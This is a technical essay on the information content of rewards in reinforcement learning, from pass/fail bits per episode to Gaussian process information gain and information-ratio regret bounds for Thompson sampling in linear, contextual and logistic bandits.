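The pass rate matters even when episodes are short. An untrained model that has to guess one token out of 100,000 gains 16.6 bits if it is shown the right token. If it only finds out whether its guess was right, it gains 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less, although both lessons take one token. How much this matters over a whole training run depends on how long the model stays at low pass rates. If each tenfold improvement took the same amount of compute, a model that started at 1 in 100,000 would use four fifths of its compute before reaching a pass rate of 10%. That is a big assumption, and it looks doubtful at high pass rates, where the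 last few percentage points can be the hardest to gain.

A pass/fail verdict on a guess can never provide more information on average than seeing the right token, because anyone who knows the right token and the guess can work out the verdict. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the right one provides 1.49 bits on average, whereas choosing a guess with those same probabilities and learning whether it was right provides 0.91. At high pass rates, the verdict can seem to provide more if its average is compared with the information from a single outcome. For example, if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, seeing that token provides only 0.15 bits, which is less than the 0.47 bits a verdict provides when averaged over passing and failing.

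### Testing the objections

A common objection is that the learner receives much more than a number, because the algorithm turns each reward into a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the list has 8 billion entries, so it seems to contain more than one bit.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages and the "trajectory scores" completely determine the gradient in GRPO. An attempt's trajectory score is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. It depends only on the attempt and the current weights, which are both set before the reward arrives. A single attempt with a pass/fail reward and a fixed point of comparison can therefore produce only two gradients, one for a pass and one for a fail, however many entries the gradient has. A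 given group of 16 attempts allows at most 65,535 different updates, or just under 16 bits, because the all-pass and all-fail groups give the same update.

The entries also contain a lot of other information, but most of it records the model's own random choices about what to attempt. Someone who examined the weights afterwards might recover much of it. The objection is right that one bit can change a great deal, since a single reward can settle which of two complete plans a robot follows from then on.

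A trainer can also give rewards during the episode. If a rule gives a pass or a fail for each of 50 steps, the ceiling rises to 50 bits, or less if the verdicts tend to agree. The 1-bit limit therefore applies to a single pass-or-fail reward per episode, not to reward training in general. Dividing the final reward among the steps, or predicting it from earlier rewards, may help the algorithm learn but adds no new information about the objective. Ord considered giving a 32-bit score for partial success, but doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The formula for Gaussian noise supports his doubt unless the scores are extremely precise.

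The most serious objection is that some bits are more valuable than others. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any one task, such as, in Ord's example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas a reward is about the task itself. Morris and colleagues add that rewards help to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, because over many attempts the features that lead to success go along with high rewards and the others average out. A model that learns by copying a worked solution doesn't get this information, so it has to treat every token as equally important. The essay that credits Ord and Patel likewise accepts their count but argues that the few bits from rewards are "precisely targeted".

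I think this objection succeeds against the comparison, but not against the ceiling. Ord's 3 bits per token measure uncertainty about text, while his 1 bit per episode measures uncertainty about success at a task. A fair comparison would count only the information in the text that bears on the optimal policy. For episodes of 10,000 tokens, the two kinds of training would provide the same amount of relevant information per token if one bit in 30,000 from the text were relevant to the task. For episodes of a million tokens, the fraction would be one in 3 million. Nobody seems to know the true fraction, and it must vary enormously between tasks. Text on the internet helps a model a lot in learning to write Python, but it gives almost no help to a robot looking for one shelf in a particular warehouse.

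Ord suspects that the difference will affect the breadth of a model's abilities. Reward training can make a model very good at the tasks its developers chose, but he expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from pre-training on text about a wide range of subjects. This is a conjecture about what the model learns from the information it receives, and a ceiling on the amount of information is not enough to confirm it.

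The amount of information also depends on who wrote the text. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and an expert shows it a correct solution. Under simple assumptions, the solution provides about 10 bits, as much as the one success the model could expect from 1,000 attempts of its own. If the trainer instead collects the model's own successful attempts and trains the model to predict every token in them, the extra tokens add no information, because the model wrote them itself. The only new information is which attempts passed.

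## Add up the information over many episodes

Information from separate episodes adds up by the chain rule, as long as each episode counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. Write τₜ and Rₜ for the trajectory and reward of episode t, and suppose that the trajectories alone reveal nothing about the objective. Over T episodes,

I(θ; all T episodes) = Σ I(θ; Rₜ | τₜ, earlier episodes) ≤ T × C,

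where C is the most that one reward can tell, such as 1 bit for a pass/fail reward. The total also can't exceed the uncertainty that the learner started with, so it is at most the smaller of T × C and H(θ). The same holds for the optimal action, with H(A*) in place of H(θ).

If the pass rate changes during training, one can add up the ceilings for each episode to get a ceiling for the whole run. Suppose a learner is expected to pass half of its first 20,000 episodes and 99% of the next 80,000. The first 20,000 give at most 20,000 bits and the rest at most 6,500, so the ceiling for the run is 26,500 bits rather than 100,000.

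Even this limit is usually far too high, because it counts every reward as entirely new information. The other limit, H(θ), doesn't help when the objective includes continuous quantities, because its entropy is then typically infinite. A useful limit on the total has to account for how much each reward repeats what earlier ones revealed.

### Why later rewards add less

Suppose the learner takes the same action twice, and the noise in the two rewards is independent. The second reward adds

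I(θ; R₂ | R₁) = H(R₂ | R₁) − H(R₂ | θ).

The last term is the noise, which is the same in both episodes. The term before it is the learner's uncertainty about the second reward, and seeing the first reward does not increase this uncertainty on average. The second reward therefore adds at most as much information as the first. As the learner gets better at predicting the reward, its uncertainty approaches the noise and the information gained approaches zero.

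This can happen quickly, as it does for the warehouse robot whose faulty sensor misreads one episode in ten. Its first trial of route 1 gives 0.25 bits of information about which route is best, and a second adds 0.14. However often the robot repeats the trial, the total never passes 0.54 bits, because the trials can reveal only whether route 1 is the best. If it isn't, seven equally likely candidates remain.

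A learner can always learn more about a continuous quantity, but each further detail takes more episodes. Suppose parcels sometimes fall off the robot on route 1, so the robot succeeds on that route with an unknown probability p. The learner initially treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and an accurate sensor reports each success or failure.

| Episodes on route 1 | Total bits about p | Bits from the next episode | Typical error in p |
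|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 0.00007 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 0.0000007 | 0.0004 |

Every hundredfold increase in episodes makes the error ten times smaller, which gives the learner one more decimal digit of p, or 3.3 bits. From the second row on, each total is therefore 3.3 bits higher than the last. Although a million pass/fail rewards could carry a million bits, here they carry fewer than ten.

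### Half a bit per parameter for each doubling

The same pattern holds for models with many unknown numbers, or parameters. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, compared a Bayesian learner's predictions with those of someone who knows the true parameters. They measured the gap by relative entropy, which is the expected number of extra bits the learner would need to record the data. For d parameters and T observations, the gap approaches

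(d/2) log T + c,

where c does not grow with T. Averaged over the prior, this gap is exactly the mutual information between the parameters and the data. Jorma Rissanen had found the same leading term in the 1980s, when he studied how briefly one can describe data whose parameters are unknown.

Counting the cells that a learner can tell apart shows where the formula comes from. The textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* explains that the posterior eventually takes the shape of a bell curve in a smooth model, where a small change in a parameter causes a small change in the reward probabilities. The curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, because random errors partly cancel when averaged. If a parameter could initially lie anywhere in a range of width 1, the learner can eventually tell apart about √T cells within that range. With d parameters there are about T^(d/2) cells, and picking one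 takes (d/2) log₂ T bits. The constant c accounts for the width of the prior and how strongly the rewards depend on each parameter.

Each doubling of the number of episodes therefore adds about half a bit per parameter, although the twentieth doubling takes half a million times as many episodes as the first.

Clarke and Barron assumed independent observations from a single distribution. A learner's rewards violate this assumption because the learner chooses its actions based on earlier rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtained a comparable result, under mild technical conditions, for observations that depend on one another and whose probabilities change over time.

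### A hundred parameters and a million episodes

Problems like those of Dong and Van Roy have an exact formula that holds for any number of episodes. In these problems, the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's d known features. The features form a vector x of length at most 1, and the unknown weights are the parameters θ. Each reward includes Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the learner's prior for each parameter is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

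The posterior is then Gaussian as well. Its covariance matrix, which records the uncertainty in every direction of θ, is the inverse of

M = I + Σ xₜxₜᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the episodes. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant that depends only on d. Subtracting the posterior entropy from the prior entropy gives

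total information = ½ log₂ det M.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived the equivalent formula by using the chain rule to add up the term for a noisy score, ½ log(1 + S/N), over the episodes. S shrinks as the learner becomes more certain of the expected reward.

It remains to find how large the determinant can be. It equals the product of the d eigenvalues of M, each of which says how precisely the learner knows θ in one direction. Their sum is at most d + T, because each episode adds the squared length of x, which is at most 1. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so no eigenvalue can do better than 1 + T/d without another doing worse. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, use this argument to obtain the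 bound

total information ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + T/d).

With 100 parameters and a million episodes, the bound is 50 × log₂ 10,001, or about 664 bits. A single reward can carry at most half a bit at the start, when S and N are both 1, so multiplying that limit by a million would allow 500,000 bits.

A learner can reach the 664 bits exactly. To do so, it has to test each of 100 perpendicular directions 10,000 times, which reduces the standard deviation of each parameter from 1 to about 0.01 and yields 6.6 bits per parameter. Half of the total, 333 bits, comes from the first 10,000 episodes, and the rest takes the other 990,000.

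The total isn't very sensitive to the assumed variances. If the noise variance were 100 instead of 1, the million episodes would provide only as much information as 10,000 episodes do at variance 1, and the total would fall by half, to 333 bits. If the prior variance were 100 instead, the total would rise to 997 bits, because the learner would have more to find out.

These bits are about θ, and the limit on information about the optimal action may be much lower. With 1,000 actions, that limit is at most 10 bits, so at least 654 of the 664 bits would be about how good the actions are, beyond identifying the best one.

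### Maximum information gain

A fixed list of features is a strong assumption. A temperature map or a robot's speed as a function of its gait may have no known formula, but a learner can still expect similar actions to earn similar rewards. A Gaussian process expresses this expectation as a prior over functions. Under this prior, the expected rewards of any finite set of actions follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance for each pair.

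Srinivas and colleagues defined the maximum information gain, γ_T, as the most that T rewards can reveal about the unknown function when one chooses the T actions to be as informative as possible:

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K/N).

K is the matrix of covariances between the chosen actions, and N is again the noise variance. γ_T is a maximum over every choice of actions, so it limits how much information any learner with this prior can gain.

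One of their examples was a network of 46 temperature sensors in an office building, with noise variance equal to 5% of the signal variance. If the temperatures at the 46 places were unrelated and equally variable, one reading from each sensor would give 46 × 2.2 = 101 bits. If all the places always had the same temperature, the 46 readings would give only 4.9 bits, because they would all measure the same number. The total for the real building lies between these, since nearby places tend to be warm or cold together.

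Finding the most informative set of actions is computationally hard, but bounding how much information it provides is simple. The information has diminishing returns, so a learner that always tries the action whose reward it is most uncertain about gets at least 63% of the maximum. Dividing the information from this greedy sequence by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on γ_T. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on which actions the learner has tried and not on the rewards it received, so one can calculate the bound before the first episode.

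#### How smoothness sets the growth

How fast γ_T grows depends mainly on how smooth the learner expects the function to be. In the table, d is the number of dimensions in which actions vary, and ν is a parameter of the Matérn kernels, a common family in which a larger ν means a smoother function.

| What the learner expects | Growth of the bound on γ_T |
|---|---|
| A linear function | d log T |
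| A very smooth function (squared exponential kernel) | (log T)^(d+1) |
| A rougher function (Matérn kernel) | T^(d/(2ν+d)), times a power of log T |
| Unrelated rewards for more than T actions | T |

Vakili and colleagues explain these rates by splitting the function into features, ordered from the broadest to the finest. They count the first D features as ordinary parameters and allow all the others together a small amount of information per episode. Up to a constant factor, this gives

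γ_T ≤ D log T + T × (variance in the remaining features).

The best D makes the two terms about equal and is roughly the effective number of parameters. It grows with T because more episodes let the learner average away more noise and detect finer features. For a very smooth function, the variance in the finer features falls off so quickly that D only needs to grow like (log T)^d, while for a rough function D has to grow like a power of T.

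For Matérn kernels, this method gives a much tighter bound than the original. With two-dimensional actions and ν = 2.5, the bound of Srinivas and colleagues grows like T^0.55 and the newer one like T^0.29. If we ignore logarithmic factors, a hundredfold increase in episodes multiplies the first by 12 and the second by less than 4. Vakili and colleagues found that their rates match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

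The remaining improvements are smaller. For the squared exponential kernel, Iwazaki's *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) divides the old rate by (log log T)^d, using natural logarithms. At a million episodes and in two dimensions, this factor is about 7, but the bounds also contain unspecified constants, so the limit itself may not be seven times lower. The Matérn bound of Vakili and colleagues assumes that the features in the expansion all stay below some fixed size. Iwazaki questions this assumption, since it is unclear whether it holds for actions in a region of arbitrary shape. Without it, the best available bound is larger by a factor of log T.

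### Where the logarithmic law fails

The law holds only when there are many more episodes than parameters. In the linear example, a learner with a million parameters could try a new direction in each of a million episodes, and every reward would provide the full half bit, for a total of 500,000 bits. Something similar happens when a trainer gives the learner a long series of unrelated problems, since success at one gives no information about the next.

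A model's parameter count doesn't show whether it is in this position, because many of the parameters may hardly matter. Suppose 100 of the million parameters account for nearly all of the learner's uncertainty, and the rest together contribute at most 0.0001 to the variance of any expected reward. By the bound of Vakili and colleagues, these other 999,900 parameters add at most 72 bits to the earlier 664. If that limit were 0.01 instead, they could add 7,200 bits, and the logarithmic term would be a minor part of the total. The effective number of parameters therefore depends on the prior, which is hard to state for a neural network.

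The law also fails when the objective changes during training. Suppose that after each episode, the correct shelf in the warehouse changes with probability 1/100 to one of the other seven, chosen at random. Each episode then adds 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether the correct shelf has changed and, if so, to which one. Over 1,000 episodes, the sequence of correct shelves has an entropy of about 112 bits, so the rewards may keep providing information at a steady rate throughout training. But the learner never has more than 3 bits of information about which shelf is currently correct, and most of what it has learned is about which shelves were correct earlier.

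A third exception involves sharp thresholds. Suppose a trainer fails every answer above a secret word limit, which is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values. A learner that can control its answers' length can find the limit by halving the range each time, gaining one bit from each of ten episodes. If the limit could be any real number, the learner could gain a bit per episode indefinitely, and its error would halve each time instead of shrinking like 1/√T. Learning is this fast because the verdict has no noise and flips abruptly at the limit, so the model isn't smooth. With a grader that becomes gradually stricter as answers get longer, the logarithmic law would apply again.

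### Settling on one action

All the upper bounds above allow the learner to choose actions for the information they provide. A learner optimizing for reward will usually find a good action and repeat it instead.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) calculates the extreme case, in which every episode takes the best action. The total information is then ½ log(1 + T/N), the same as for a single unknown number. In the example with 100 parameters, a million repetitions of one action give 10 bits instead of 664.

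A more realistic learner explores first. Suppose it tests all 100 directions equally for 10,000 episodes, which gives it 333 bits, and then repeats one action for the remaining 990,000. The repeated episodes add only 6.6 bits, all about that action's direction. In the other 99 directions, the learner's standard deviation stays at 0.1 however long training continues. If the trainer later withdraws the repeated action, the learner must choose a replacement using what it knew after the first 1% of its training.

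Iwazaki also simulated this with GP-UCB, a method that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the expected reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The simulation ran for 200 episodes, with actions along a line and a noise variance of 3, and the choices concentrated near the best action. From about episode 30, the information grew much as it would have if the learner had repeated a single action, while a method that always tried the most uncertain action kept gaining information faster. Iwazaki proves a version of this for sufficiently smooth Matérn functions. As GP-UCB narrows its search, the bound on the information available from the region it still visits grows only like a power of log T, whereas the bound for the whole range of actions grows like a power of T. Iwazaki has not extended the proof to Thompson sampling, because existing analyses of it lack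 some of the guarantees his proof relies on.

In the warehouse where wrong routes may earn 0.5 or nothing, identifying what every route earns takes 10 bits. A robot that tries the routes in order and finds on its third attempt that route 3 earns 1 has no reason to try the other five. It will therefore never learn 5 bits about the reward rule, one for each untried route, however many deliveries it makes. On average over the possible positions of the best route, the robot never learns 3.5 of the 10 bits.

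This is not a fault in the robot, because those bits could not increase its reward. Settling early loses reward when the learner has not yet found the best action. A learner that always takes the action with the highest expected reward so far is "too greedy too soon", in the words of Srinivas and colleagues, and tends to get stuck on an action that is merely better than its neighbours. Collecting all 664 bits also loses reward, because the learner must spend as many episodes on directions that earn nothing as on those that earn the most.

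## Bound the cost of learning with the information ratio

An episode that loses reward may still be worthwhile if it helps to show which action is best. Russo and Van Roy measure this exchange with the information ratio, which for episode t is

Γₜ = (expected regret in episode t)² / I(A*; Aₜ, Yₜ).

Aₜ is the action the learner takes, and Yₜ is what it then observes, which includes the reward and sometimes more. Both parts of the ratio are conditioned on the results of earlier episodes. A small ratio means the learner risks losing much reward only when it expects to learn a lot about the best action.

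On the first trial, the warehouse robot with an accurate sensor has an expected loss of 7/8 of a parcel and an expected information gain of 0.54 bits, or 0.377 nats, so the ratio is (7/8)²/0.377 = 2.03. When only two routes remain, the expected loss is 1/2 and the expected gain is 0.693 nats, so the ratio is (1/2)²/0.693 = 0.36. The calculations below use nats because one of the inequalities is simplest in that unit.

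Squaring the regret puts it on the same scale as information. When two actions differ slightly in expected reward, the information in one noisy reward is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. If the difference halves, the learner needs about four times as many trials to detect it.

### Three steps from the ratio to the theorem

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. Russo and Van Roy's central theorem is that

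Bayesian regret over T episodes ≤ √(Γ × H(A*) × T).

The proof takes three steps. Write Iₜ for the information that the learner expects from episode t.

1. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in episode t equals √(Γₜ × Iₜ), which is at most √Γ × √Iₜ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. With √Iₜ as the numbers, the total regret is at most √(Γ × T × ΣIₜ).
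3. By the chain rule, the average of ΣIₜ over all possible histories is the information that the T episodes together give about A*. This cannot exceed the learner's initial uncertainty, H(A*).

For the robot, the ratio is largest on the first trial, which gives Γ = 2.03, and H(A*) = ln 8 = 2.08 nats. Over seven episodes, the theorem bounds the regret at 5.4, and the actual regret is 3.5. Over 100 episodes, the bound rises to 20.6, but the actual regret is still 3.5 because the robot has stopped making mistakes.

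The second step causes most of this gap. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only if every episode gives the same amount of information, so the theorem allows for a learner that gains information slowly and steadily, whereas the robot gets all of its information in the first seven episodes.

### Why K actions give a ratio of at most K/2

The theorem requires an upper bound on the information ratio that holds whatever the learner has seen so far. For Thompson sampling with K actions and rewards in a range of width 1, that bound is K/2.

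Let p(a) be the current probability that action a is optimal. Thompson sampling takes action a with this same probability. Let m(a) be the reward the learner expects from a, and m(a | b) the reward it would expect from a if it knew that b was optimal. Then

expected regret = Σ p(a) × [m(a | a) − m(a)].

Someone who knew the optimal action would take a with probability p(a), and only when a was the best. The learner takes a with the same probability, but without knowing whether a is the best. The regret is therefore how much this knowledge would increase the expected reward.

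The expected information has a similar form:

information = ΣΣ p(a) × p(b) × D(a, b),

where the double sum runs over every pair of actions. D(a, b) is the relative entropy between two distributions for the outcome of a, the one that would hold if b were optimal and the one the learner holds now. It is large when learning that b is optimal would greatly change what the learner expects to see after taking a.

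The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, now for a sum of K terms, gives

(expected regret)² ≤ K × Σ p(a)² × [m(a | a) − m(a)]².

The sum on the right contains only the pairs in which a and b are the same action. The other pairs cannot be negative, so including them can only make the right side larger:

(expected regret)² ≤ K × ΣΣ p(a) × p(b) × [m(a | b) − m(a)]².

Pinsker's inequality limits how much two expected rewards can differ when their distributions are hard to tell apart. For rewards in a range of width 1, the squared difference between the expected rewards is at most half the relative entropy in nats. Replacing each squared difference in the double sum with D(a, b)/2 gives half the information, so the squared regret is at most K/2 times the information.

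With eight routes, the limit is 4, about twice the robot's true ratio on its first trial. If rewards range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the limit on the ratio rises by a factor of 10,000 and the limit on regret by a factor of 100. Russo and Van Roy also extend the argument to rewards without a fixed range, if extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve.

### Ten actions and 10,000 episodes

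With ten actions, Γ is at most 5. If each is equally likely to be the best, H(A*) is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, and the regret over 10,000 episodes is at most

√(5 × 2.30 × 10,000) ≈ 339,

or 0.034 per episode. The limit grows with the square root of T, so with 100 times as many episodes the total is ten times larger and the average per episode ten times smaller.

If the learner gives one action a prior probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy falls to 0.078 nats and the limit to about 62. Even a learner that ignored its rewards and always took that action would lose at most 100 on average over 10,000 episodes, because it would lose at most 1 per episode and has only a 1% chance of having the wrong action. For runs shorter than about 3,900 episodes, this simple argument gives a tighter limit than the theorem does.

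The factor K/2 assumes that entropy is measured in nats. Using bits by mistake gives a limit of 408 instead of 339 for ten equally likely actions, which is still valid but 20% higher than necessary.

The theorem's limit of 339 is at most about 21 times too high for the hardest prior. Russo and Van Roy cite a 2013 result by Bubeck and Liu that, for any K and T, some prior makes every learner lose at least √(KT)/20 on average, which is 16 in this example. Bubeck and Liu also proved an upper limit for Thompson sampling, 14√(KT), that does not depend on the entropy. This limit grows more slowly with the number of actions, but it is 4,427 here. It is lower than the theorem's limit only when H(A*) exceeds 392 nats, which requires more than 10¹⁷⁰ actions.

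Total regret cannot exceed T when rewards lie in a range of width 1, so the theorem gives a tighter bound only once T is larger than Γ × H(A*). This takes 12 episodes with ten equally likely actions and 6.9 million with a million unrelated actions.

### When one action reveals something about others

The bound K/2 holds even when trying one action gives the learner no information about the others. Often it gives some, and the ratio is then smaller.

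At one extreme, the learner sees what every action would have earned. For example, an investor who can hold one of 1,000 shares each day can look up all their prices afterwards. The investor learns the same thing whichever share they hold, so the bound doesn't need a sum over the K actions and the factor of K disappears. Pinsker's inequality alone shows that the information ratio is at most 1/2.

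Linear rewards, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's d features, lie in between. Russo and Van Roy put the differences m(a | b) − m(a) in a K × K table and multiply each entry by √(p(a) × p(b)). The diagonal entries sum to the expected regret, and by Pinsker's inequality the squares of all the entries sum to at most half the information.

For any such table, the squared diagonal sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. The rank is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Because d weights determine all the rewards, the rank is at most d however many actions there are, so the ratio is at most d/2. If the K actions have nothing in common, each needs its own feature, so d equals K and the bound is K/2 again.

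Russo and Van Roy also consider a manager who funds m of d projects, earns the average of their results, and sees each result separately. If the projects' results are independent given what the manager already knows, the information ratio is at most d/(2m²).

| What the learner sees | Limit on Γ | Example with 10,000 episodes | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of one of K unrelated actions | K/2 | 1,000 actions | 5,877 |
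| A reward that is linear in d features | d/2 | 1,000 actions, 20 features | 831 |
| The result of each of m chosen projects | d/(2m²) | 5 projects out of 20 | 196 |
| The outcome of every action | 1/2 | 1,000 actions | 186 |

The examples assume that every action, or every set of projects, is equally likely to be the best. For linear rewards and for full information, earlier researchers had found priors under which no learner's regret grows more slowly than the theorem's bound. In the other two cases, the bound may be too high by a logarithmic factor.

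*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies Thompson sampling with linear rewards, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Its upper bound on regret has two parts. The first comes from initial exploration and is proportional to the prior's standard deviation. The second grows with √T and depends on the noise and the number of features, but hardly at all on the prior. A vague prior therefore adds a one-off amount of regret and makes little difference to the regret in later episodes.

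### How many episodes can be costly

The theorem limits a total, but the same argument also says something about speed. By the definition of the ratio, the squared expected regret in each episode is at most Γ × Iₜ. Adding up the episodes and using the chain rule again gives

Σ (expected regret in episode t)² ≤ Γ × H(A*),

on average over possible histories. The number of episodes does not appear on the right. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, note that for Thompson sampling the sum therefore stays finite even if the learner never stops.

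For ten equally likely actions, Γ × H(A*) is 11.51. Every episode with an expected regret of 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most 11.51/0.01, or about 1,151, however long the learner runs. The limit rises to about 4,600 for episodes with an expected regret of 0.05 or more, and to about 115,000 for 0.01 or more. If one action has 99% of the prior probability, the limit for an expected regret of 0.1 or more falls to 39.

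The inequality allows high-regret episodes to come after a long run of low-regret ones, so it doesn't show that the learner performs well from episode 1,152 onwards. The 1,151 is also an average over possible histories, and a particular run can exceed it. The average alone guarantees only that the chance of more than 11,510 high-regret episodes is at most one in ten.

Expected regret here means the average loss under the learner's beliefs, so the robot's first trial has positive expected regret even if the robot happens to pick the right route.

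Even a sensible method can have an infinite sum of squared regrets. If a learner values each future reward a little less than the one before, the best strategy is a rule called the Gittins index. Qu and colleagues explain that this rule eventually settles on one action and that, with positive probability, the action is the wrong one. The learner then keeps losing reward, so the sum is infinite.

Thompson sampling keeps the sum finite but does not minimise it. Qu and colleagues worked out the policy that minimises it, and compared the two on a problem with one action of known value and one of uncertain value. Over 20,000 simulated runs, the policy that minimised squared regret also had substantially lower ordinary regret, although the theory does not guarantee this.

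### Near-optimal targets

When actions are very numerous, the entropy of the best one can be so large that the theorem becomes useless. Dong and Van Roy avoid this with the "blurry" version of θ described earlier, with cells small enough that confusing two objectives in the same cell costs at most ε. Writing ψ for the cell that contains θ, they prove that Thompson sampling satisfies

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ × I(θ; ψ) × T) + ε × T.

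If one chooses the cells as well as possible, the information in this formula becomes a form of the rate-distortion function.

The proof compares Thompson sampling, in each episode, with an imaginary learner that only tries to find the right cell. Thompson sampling's expected regret exceeds the imaginary learner's regret, measured against that learner's coarser target, by at most ε. Thompson sampling also gains at least as much information about the cell as the imaginary learner does. That information therefore bounds all of Thompson sampling's regret except ε per episode. Thompson sampling doesn't need to choose a margin or define cells, because they appear only in the proof.

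For linear rewards, the imaginary learner's ratio is at most d/2, and identifying the cell takes at most d × ln(1 + 1/ε) nats. With 20 features and a million episodes, a margin of 0.1 gives a limit of about 122,000, of which 100,000 comes from the ε × T term. Reducing the margin to 0.003 lowers the limit to about 37,000, but reducing it further to 0.0001 raises the limit to about 43,000, because finer cells take more information to tell apart. All three limits hold for the same learner, so we can use the lowest.

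These figures do not depend on the number of actions. With only 1,000 actions, the original theorem gives a much lower limit of 8,300. Dong and Van Roy's result matters when the number of actions is very large or infinite. Its limit then exceeds the best possible growth rate, d√T, only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm.

### When the best action depends on context

A website can identify each reader before it recommends an article. Such information is called context, and the best action may depend on it. The third step of the proof then fails, because the chain rule adds up information about a single quantity, A*, and the best action may now change from one episode to the next.

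*Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Papini and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its example, one action has a loss, the opposite of reward, of 0.99 if action 2 is best for the current reader, 0.999 if action 3 is best, and so on. A learner that always takes this action can tell from the loss which action was best for each reader, but only after choosing the wrong one. Its information ratio is small in every episode, yet it incurs nearly the maximum loss each time and learns nothing about other readers.

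One solution is to treat a complete policy, with an action for every context, as the learning target. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* does this and obtains the same K/2, though it defines Γ as the square root of the ratio and so reports the square root of K/2. But the best policy can have high entropy. With 1,000 unrelated contexts and ten actions in each, the entropy can reach 2,303 nats, and the theorem's limit for 10,000 episodes is then above 10,000, so it rules nothing out. Neu and colleagues also point out that such analyses assume contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution.

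They instead replace information about the best action with information about θ, and call the result the lifted information ratio. Unlike the best action, θ stays the same throughout, so the chain rule works again and

Bayesian regret ≤ √(lifted ratio × H(θ) × T).

The contexts can now come in any order, even one an adversary chooses in response to what the learner has done, as long as the adversary doesn't know θ. For Thompson sampling with pass/fail results, the lifted ratio is at most 2K, and for linear ones it is at most d/2. With ten actions, 10,000 episodes and 1,000 values of θ that the learner considers equally likely, the limit is 1,175.

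The bound of 2K can be far too high when failures are rare. Neu and colleagues show that the lifted ratio is at most twice the sum of the actions' expected losses. If each of the ten actions fails 5% of the time, the ratio is at most 1 instead of 20, and the bound on regret falls to 263.

The drawback is that H(θ) can be much larger than the entropy of the best action, especially if θ includes things that don't affect rewards. In the warehouse, for example, including the trainer's reason for wanting the parcel on that shelf adds a bit to H(θ) and raises the bound on regret, even though it makes the task no harder. An analyst who only wants to bound regret should leave such things out of θ.

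### Pass/fail rewards under a logistic model

A pass/fail reward does not fit the linear model well, because a weighted sum of features can go below 0 or above 1 and a probability cannot. The logistic model converts the sum into a probability:

probability of passing = exp(βs) / (1 + exp(βs)),

where s measures how well the action matches θ and lies between −1 and 1. The number β sets how steep the curve is. When β is 1, even a perfect match passes only 73% of the time. When β is 10, it passes more than 99.99% of the time, and an action with s = −1 almost never passes.

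Learning should become easier as β grows, because each verdict is more reliable. Yet most earlier bounds on regret grew like e^β, increasing about 8,000-fold from β = 1 to β = 10. Dong and Van Roy conjectured in 2018, based on computations, that the information ratio of Thompson sampling depends only on the number of dimensions. Neu and colleagues removed the exponential factor in 2022, but their bound grows with the number of actions.

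Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, proved that for every β

Γ ≤ 4.5 × d/α².

Here α measures how well the available actions cover the possible objectives. Each θ has an action that matches it best, and α is the smallest value of s among these best matches. If every θ has a perfect match, α is 1. If some θ has no action with s above 0, α is 0 and the result gives no limit.

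With α = 1, the bound on the ratio is nine times the d/2 for linear rewards. The proof shows that the information is at least twice the variance in the passing probability due to the learner's uncertainty about θ. To compare regret with information, it then bounds the squared regret by d times the variance of a modified curve. This second variance is at most nine times the first, and the factor of nine comes from the limiting case in which the curve is a sharp step.

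The resulting limit on regret is

(3d/α) × √(T × ln √(3 + 6βT/d)).

With d = 20, α = 1 and a million episodes, this limit is about 164,000 for β = 10 and 176,000 for β = 100, so making the curve ten times steeper adds only 7%. These totals allow an average loss of 0.16 or more per episode. The result is valuable for showing how the limit grows, but its constants are too large to predict a learner's loss usefully.

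Some dependence on β seems unavoidable. A 2019 paper by Dong, Ma and Van Roy showed that on some logistic problems, no learner can have a regret bound that does not depend on β, grows only polynomially with d and grows more slowly than T. Gouverneur and colleagues found an error elsewhere in that paper. It applied Dong and Van Roy's theorem for near-optimal targets using a bound on Thompson sampling's own information ratio, but the theorem requires the ratio of the imaginary learner.

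A trainer who designs the actions can control α. Gouverneur and colleagues show that at most 2d × 3ᵈ⁻¹ well-chosen actions are enough to give every θ of length 1 a match of at least 1/2. This bound is 54 actions in three dimensions and about 46 billion in 20.

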